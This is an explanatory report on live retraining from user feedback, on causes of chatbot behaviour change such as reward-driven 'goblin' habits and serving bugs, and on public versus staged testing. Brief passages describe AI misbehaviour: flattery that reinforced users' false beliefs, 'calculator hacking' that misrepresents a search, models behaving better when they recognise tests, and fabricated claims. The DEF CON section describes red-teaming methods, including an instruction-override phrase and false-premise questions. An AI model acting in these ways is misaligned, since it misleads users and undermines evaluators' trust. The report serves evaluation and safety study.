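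Each cycle produces a separate checkpoint, so Cursor should be able to return to an earlier one if it keeps them. Its account describes fixing the reward after a hack but doesn't mention restoring an older model, so it is unclear how often Cursor restores one or how quickly it could. Microsoft's only documented remedies for Tay were deleting tweets and switching it off.

### Proposals for ordinary conversation

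Whether an edit stays in the code is a fairly solid signal for Cursor. Conversation has no equivalent, so researchers have tried to learn from the user's next message.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model as its own teacher. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original reply if it had known. For token i, the training signal is

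Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ].

Here x is the conversation before the reply, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply already written, and o is the user's next message. If the complaint makes a token less likely, A is negative and training discourages that token. In this example, training would discourage the unnecessary words after "yes".

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9 to 46.1, although the smaller model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. None of the main tests measured flattery or willingness to cause harm. That omission matters because the researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, their method optimises the model for whatever its current user wants, so a user who wants praise would get more of it. The model's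 existing safety training offers some protection, since a demand for a slur would reinforce the slur only if the demand made the model more likely to write it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe a live version that updates the model after each user message. They tested continual adaptation to individuals only with simulated users.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a personal agent while people are using it. Another model reads each response from the user and scores the agent's previous action as good, bad or neutral. If the response contains a useful correction, that model also turns it into a short hint for training. The system updates the agent's weights after every 16 samples. Its four main components serve the agent, host the environments it works in, judge its actions and train it. None of them tests a new version before people get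 it.

Several people can share one agent, and so one set of weights. In one experiment, language models played a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The shared agent learned their preferences in about 10 sessions on average, compared with 15 when each user had a separate agent. So one user's corrections can apparently help another. But these users had compatible wishes and different tasks, and none was hostile, so the experiment does not show what happens when two people want opposite things from the same model, or when one wants to make it worse for the other.

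Learning from everything users say also works badly. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered corrections from WildChat, it improved by only 2.5 points on a test based on real users' preferences and 3.3 on standard tests, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 when they filtered the corrections. Data from 1,268 people worked better than a similar amount from 10. The researchers believe a continually updated chatbot would bring major gains, but they trained on a fixed set of old conversations.

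*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, proposes a method in which a model writes down lessons from its experience and is then trained to act on them without having them in its context. The test was further from conversation, using two text-based puzzle games, and repeating the process improved the model's play. The method needs no scores from users, but a game gives reliable feedback when a move hits a wall, while people are much less consistent about what counts as a mistake.

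### No general chatbot yet

As of early December 2026, no maker of a general chatbot appears to have announced that it retrains on conversations within hours. People can help find faults without their messages becoming training data, so xAI's July 2025 statement thanking X's users, which CBS News reported, is not clear evidence of such retraining. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, inferred from Elon Musk's promise of weekly improvements that xAI was using continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning, but a company can release weekly updates without training on that week's chats.

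Cursor and Grok now both belong to SpaceX. Cursor announced the acquisition after a partnership that began in April 2026, and presented the new Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the companies could build together. The purchase went through in August, and Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX therefore has both a team that has run live retraining and a chatbot that talks to people in public. If it used Composer's method on Grok's replies on X, some of the reactions would come from people trying to make Grok say something outrageous, and replies that delighted them could be counted as successes.

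## Changes in behaviour that users notice but did not cause

General chatbots do not appear to learn from conversations within hours, yet users often complain that a chatbot has changed since last week. People use popular chatbots around the clock, so every change in behaviour follows public use, including changes that would have happened without it. The timing is therefore not evidence that public use caused the change.

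Users often cannot see what actually caused a change in behaviour. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a company can alter after release: the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters, retrieval, the tools a model can use, the amount of computation it can use for a reply, and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Of the nine companies whose public documentation the paper examined, eight kept release notes, but these covered launches more reliably than changes in behaviour. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running at any given time. Because users do not see the update, they blame what they do see, which is their own messages and other people's screenshots.

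Sometimes nothing has changed except the user. People who use a chatbot more notice more of its limitations, which can feel like a decline.

### Ways to tell the causes apart

| What to compare | What a difference suggests | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| One version with itself, twice in a row | Chance | Anyone |
| Two dated versions, asked the same questions | Different weights or default settings | Anyone with developer access, while both versions are available |
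| Replies with a setting on and off | The setting, or the sort of person who chooses it | The company |
| Replies with and without one line of the system prompt | That line | The company, and outsiders if the prompt is public |
| One dated version, asked the same questions months apart | A change in how the company runs the model, or an undisclosed replacement | Anyone who kept the old answers |

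*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone produces. People often skip this step. In the paper's example, a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. That may mean nothing, because an unchanged model also gives different results from one run to the next.

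Tests run at different times also have to use the same settings to be comparable. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's behaviour on his test questions looked normal if it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour had clearly shifted. Somebody who tested a chatbot with reasoning on in May and off in June could mistake the effect of the setting for a change in the model.

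These comparisons don't show whether users helped shape a new version's weights, as their ratings probably did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Usually only the developer can check that, by examining the training.

### The goblins

In April 2026 people found an odd instruction to the new GPT-5.5 in the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI explained itself because of the resulting talk. An outsider could easily have blamed the public, guessing that fantasy fans had filled the chat logs with goblins or that users had been upvoting them.

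OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found a different cause. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The comparison suggested that the change came with GPT-5.1 but did not identify its cause. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

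ChatGPT mentioned goblins much more often with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which settings the mentions came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have appeared more evenly across ChatGPT.

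This does not rule out users as the cause, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also be the people who ask about *Dungeons & Dragons*. OpenAI got more convincing evidence by using Codex to compare replies the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Since both replies answered the same task, differences in what users ask about cannot explain the gap.

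The remaining third of the goblin mentions came from replies without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although the reward applied only with it. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so a habit that training rewards in one setting can turn up in another.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in its next practice replies. Developers then train the model to imitate some of its own replies, which strengthens the habit further.

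An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1% of replies mention a goblin, and the reward multiplies the odds of a mention by 2.7 in each round of training. If each round starts from the model the last one produced, the rate rises from 1% to 2.7%, then 6.9%, then about 17%, without any user having to type "goblin".

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the text it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not measure how much these examples contributed to the behaviour, so their role is less certain than that of the reward signal.

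Later events fit the diagnosis. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause, never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which suggests that the habit was by then in the weights. OpenAI used the line in Codex as a stopgap, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

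OpenAI has not explained why the reward signal favoured creatures, and it did not report retraining a model without that signal to see whether the goblins disappeared. Still, the evidence suggests that a reward OpenAI designed caused the habit, and the explanation does not depend on what users wrote about. The habit became more visible when users chose Nerdy, and user complaints helped OpenAI find it.

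### Complaints about Claude

A model's behaviour can change without new weights. In August 2025 users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, because a faulty configuration gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who saw a Thai greeting in an English reply could reasonably have thought it had leaked from a stranger's chat.

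Another bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. If one of a person's requests went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

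Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make replies faster.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Users found it forgetful and repetitive.
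- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Developers who used the same models without Claude Code did not have the problem, which suggested that the cause was in the product, not the model weights.

Anthropic had tested the new line for weeks before release without seeing any harm. When it later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The company took the line out on 20 April. Like the fix to Grok's instructions in July 2025, this one did not require retraining the model.

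### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known study of change between versions, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of opinion questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

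Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion questions changed between the March and June versions. Chance does not explain a difference this large. When they asked each version the same questions twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did.

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that a model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They interpreted this as a change from one default guess to another. They also objected that the study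 had not checked whether the code was correct. The June version's code failed to run because the model had put formatting marks around it.

In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from GPT-4's code and found that its coding had improved, with 70% of the June version's programs passing their tests, compared with 52% in March. They also made the prime-number test fairer by adding 500 composite numbers. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

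That may not answer the critics on primes, because the two sets of composite numbers were different. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on such a test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The score therefore doesn't establish that the March version could test for primes, although Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

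Neither side could say whether the public had contributed to the changes. Chen and colleagues noted that user data and feedback, as well as design considerations, might lead OpenAI to update a model. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and outside researchers could only speculate about why. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly, did not address the causes. These studies document drift between versions, but they are not evidence that users corrupted ChatGPT.

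### Tracking models under a fixed name

Repeating old questions works as a test only if the name still refers to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Developers can often ask for a dated version instead, which is supposed to stay the same.

Scores also vary when nothing important has changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them daily, on about a hundred everyday tasks in the second half of August 2026. The scores moved enough from day to day to change the models' ranking, but no model got steadily better or worse.

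Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a more sensitive method. They sent the letter "x" every hour for over four months to 189 services that give developers access to models, and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They detected 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI, and 34 of them affected models whose weights are public. A company that hosts such a model normally runs the published weights unchanged, so new software, new hardware or a compressed copy of the model is a more likely cause than customers' conversations. However, the method cannot distinguish between these causes, and the companies that replied to the researchers would not give details.

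The longest comparison is in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini had the same dated version of GPT-4.1 decide 5,400 times how much to invest in a startup. He used the same set of prompts both times, varying only the founder's name and university within the set. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), though no single one passed the strictest test. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and detected no further change. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model or replaced it without saying so, and Facchini could not determine which.

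A change can also come and go. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day, in the ordinary chat interface, when its knowledge ended. It usually said January 2026. On 18 to 21 September and again on 23 and 24 September, it said the end of August, and its writing and judgements were also different on those days. The researchers concluded that Anthropic had probably been running another model or configuration under the same name. Learning from users is unlikely to explain the change, because it disappeared on 22 September and returned the next day.

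## The case for and against testing chatbots on the public

User complaints helped Anthropic trace three bugs in 2025 and led OpenAI to start the checks that eventually revealed its goblin problem. Developers therefore have good reason to want the public to try their chatbots. But any fault a user discovers has already reached at least one person.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a chatbot does something terrible in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in n conversations is

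1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations on average, there is about a 1% chance of seeing it in 1,000 private tests. In a million public conversations, it is almost certain to appear, and will do so ten times on average.

| Conversations | Failures expected | Chance of at least one | Failure rates that a clean run makes implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | Above 1 in 330 |
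| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | Above 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | Above 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | Above 1 in 330,000 |

The last column uses the statistical rule of three. If n conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, because at that rate n conversations would all succeed only 5% of the time. A chatbot that passes all 1,000 of its tests could still fail up to 3,000 times in its first million public conversations.

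This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the public will type, which they rarely are. Professional testers try to make a chatbot fail, so they find some failures much sooner than the table indicates. Other failures occur only with users unlike any of the testers.

Public testing also reveals a failure only if somebody notices it. Sharma and colleagues found that fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million Claude conversations had severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality. They also describe about 50 cases in which users adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, which led some of them to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most users in these cases expressed continued belief rather than regret, and people who are still convinced have no reason to complain. If only one in ten affected people reports a problem, a failure rate of ten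 per million conversations produces an average of one report per million, with a 37% chance of none.

Developers can get more information from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given question draws out a bad reply, even if the model refused when they asked it. They convert this to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores in a test follow an approximately straight line:

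log(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

Here ψₙ is the score that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to predict the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But they assumed the public would ask the same sorts of questions as the testers, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

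### What real users do differently

The best evidence that testers cannot replace users comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models were given the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for people without the chatbots.

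In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these problems well. The simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real people and varied less. These three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions, but a developer would still have to test it with people to find out.

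This supports testing with real users, which doesn't necessarily require a company to release a chatbot to the public first. Bean and colleagues recruited their participants and assigned them fictional illnesses, so nobody who received bad advice was relying on it.

### Public trials in 2022 and 2023

Google was cautious with AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its language model LaMDA. People had to request access, and SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Google began on 25 August with small groups in the United States. The app offered three narrow activities: exploring an imagined place, breaking a goal into tasks, and talking about dogs. Google (2022) said it had tested LaMDA internally for a year, hired people to attack it and added filters, and that these steps had minimised the risk but not eliminated it. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, which is more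 informative than a thumbs up. Google's announcement included no failure rates. Limiting a chatbot to a few topics reduces the risk that it will embarrass its maker, but the maker also learns less about how it would handle other topics.

Meta was much less cautious that November with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text. It put a public demo online, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said that Galactica could generate a paper with references and formulas from a short request. Users found that it also produced "alarmingly plausible nonsense", as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) put it in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Michael Black, a computer scientist quoted by Silicon Republic, warned that such text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect.

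According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, Galactica's filter rejected requests for text about racism and AIDS, both of which scientists study, but let through false information about other subjects. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team paused the demo on 17 November, though researchers could still get the models. Users had found a serious fault within three days, but the examples they posted do not show how often Galactica was wrong. Galactica made up science from the start, so users had not taught it to do so.

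In August 2023 the hacker convention DEF CON hosted a public contest to find faults in eight language models. The developers who took part included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Austin Carson, one of the organisers, told KQED that people with different backgrounds have different linguistic styles and ways of thinking. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. They submitted 2,702 of their attempts for judging, and ITPro Today reported how many succeeded:

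| What contestants tried to get | Share of submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Faulty maths | 76% |
| False claims about geography | 61% |
| False claims about the law | 45% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

Contestants chose what to submit and were trying to make the models fail, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. The models also differed widely, and some had little safety training. But the results indicate which faults were easiest to find. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, then a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. When one contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the model described Qatar's large reserves of iron ore.

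The contest's organisers warn, in a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), that users may accidentally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear. The contest therefore supports the provocation claim, but confident errors, rather than slurs, were the easiest to provoke. The organisers held another event in 2024, which CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found less flashy and closer to a realistic evaluation.

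### The UK government's chatbot

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using guidance on the British government's website, is a recent example of a staged release. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* describes an early pilot with 1,000 invited users. About 70% found the answers useful, but the chatbot was not accurate enough for a wider release.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two later pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 in a test version of the government's app. Staff and automated tools checked the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The team also learned from real users that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer to vague questions, so they had it ask for clarification.

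On 26 March 2026 the service added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app without publicising it. More than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions before the official launch on 14 May, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by the launch, who could opt in to the chatbot.

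The service says its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts people made during the two later pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%. The service may also have failed to recognise, and so to count, tricks that looked like ordinary questions.

The 26,508 questions in those pilots gave only a 23% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions, but they were enough to reveal common errors. At 90% accuracy, about one answer in ten fell short, often because it covered only part of the question, so the quiet launch probably gave people more than a thousand such answers. The service links to the guidance and warns users to check it, which leaves some of the error-checking to them.

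In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a trial of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, a physician watched all 100 patients' conversations live. The trial excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Even if the chatbot had a perfect record with 100 patients, its true failure rate could still be 3%, and hiring enough physicians to watch a million conversations would be impractical.

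### Testing on old conversations

A developer that already has a public chatbot can test the next one on recorded conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take a conversation with an earlier model, stop after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply, which no user sees. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and look for new kinds. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data.

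In 84% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had correctly predicted the direction. On the types of harmful content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model does a sum with its web browser and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one.

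Recorded conversations have another advantage, because models can recognise ordinary tests and may behave better in them. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The simulated conversations looked much more like real ones than the standard tests did.

The bank Nubank simulates whole conversations before changing its customer service chatbots. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulations takes under ten minutes, and the method has caught failed tool calls. A batch that size would have a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and the simulations don't test what happens when the chatbot changes something in the bank's real systems. Nubank still evaluates changes with live customers.

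OpenAI's method reduces the need to test each new model on the public, but its most accurate version depends on records of earlier public use. Developers without such records could use WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a sample of a million.

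### Who pays for the failures

Critics object that public testing exposes users to harm that the developer should have prevented before release. Miller and colleagues argued after Tay that developers should test for longer before their systems can affect outsiders. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, made a related complaint about Galactica in MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). He said big companies keep releasing such systems "because they can", and because they fear somebody else will do it first. Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot, such as the X user whom Grok falsely accused of celebrating children's deaths. Screenshots can spread such a claim to far more people than the original conversation reached.

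After the Galactica demo closed, LeCun replied sarcastically that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and asked whether people were happy. But not all the critics had misused it. Enric Domingo, an engineer quoted by Silicon Republic, initially liked Galactica as a way to explore new topics. After more testing, he suspected that its references were inaccurate or incomplete.

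OpenAI made a better case for public testing after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. It said that its tests could not predict every issue, and that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes and learn what matters most to users. In ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, similarly defended trials of GOV.UK Chat, saying that thousands of real users would try it before wider use.

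The developers are right that they need many real conversations, but they can get them by releasing a new model in stages rather than to everybody at once. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a new version fails badly in one out of 100,000. If the company releases it to everyone and takes five days to withdraw it, about 5,000 people will encounter the failure. If the company pauses after 300,000 conversations to look for problems, there is a 95% chance that the failure will have occurred at least once, and on average it will have affected only three people.

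Releasing a chatbot to a small group first helps only if the company recognises the failure. OpenAI missed the problem when it tried a flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group. It has since promised early tests with volunteers, who could give more detailed criticism than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do but may not resemble the people most at risk.

### Which safeguard blocks which route

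| Safeguard | What it blocks | What still gets through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limits | Drift within a long conversation | Bad early replies and saved notes | Experiments on long chats, but no published test of a limit |
| Filters on input and output | Abusive requests, some planted text and harmful replies | Fluent falsehoods and unfamiliar tricks | Mixed, mostly from the companies themselves |
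| Separate memory for each user | One person's notes reaching another person | The user's own misleading notes, and public posts | Incidents in which people shared an agent or its storage |
| Opt-in test groups | None of the routes, but fewer people encounter a failure | Rare failures, and faults that the group enjoys | GOV.UK Chat's pilots, and OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o |
| Screening of ratings | Dishonest votes that would shape the weights | Sincere votes for flattery | Proofs, simulations and small models |
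| Tests before release | Bad habits from chat logs or ratings reaching the public | Rare failures, and anything the tests do not measure | OpenAI's forecasts, checked against later use |
| Rollback | Further harm from bad weights or instructions | Harm already done, screenshots and saved notes | Recoveries at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic |

The most detailed figures are for tests before release. They come from OpenAI, but the company published its misses as well as its successes, and outsiders can try the WildChat version themselves.

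The case for turn limits like Microsoft's is less direct. Limits suit models that get worse as a chat goes on, but not models that become more careful. A strict limit also stops people from finishing long tasks.

Companies' claims about filters need outside checks because a filter cannot count the cases it misses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real mental health conversations, shows one way to do this. A second model looked for people at risk of suicide or self-harm whom the filter had missed, and psychologists reviewed what it found. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing either program's results. Even if they found no missed cases, a sample that size could only show that the miss rate was probably below 0.5%.

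Filters can also be too sensitive. A service that coaches people between therapy sessions uses a separate program to check every conversation for danger. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) reports that human reviewers found this program unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. A company that published only the number of dangerous conversations its filter caught would leave out such mistakes.

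Separate memory works by design if the company really keeps the notes apart, but users have to trust that it does until a leak shows otherwise. Screening ratings is the measure least tested in practice, and no chatbot company is known to have reported how well its screening works.

Rollback is unusual because it can work against a failure that nobody predicted, and outsiders can see whether the behaviour stops. But rolling back GPT-4o could not undo the advice that the flattering version had already given.
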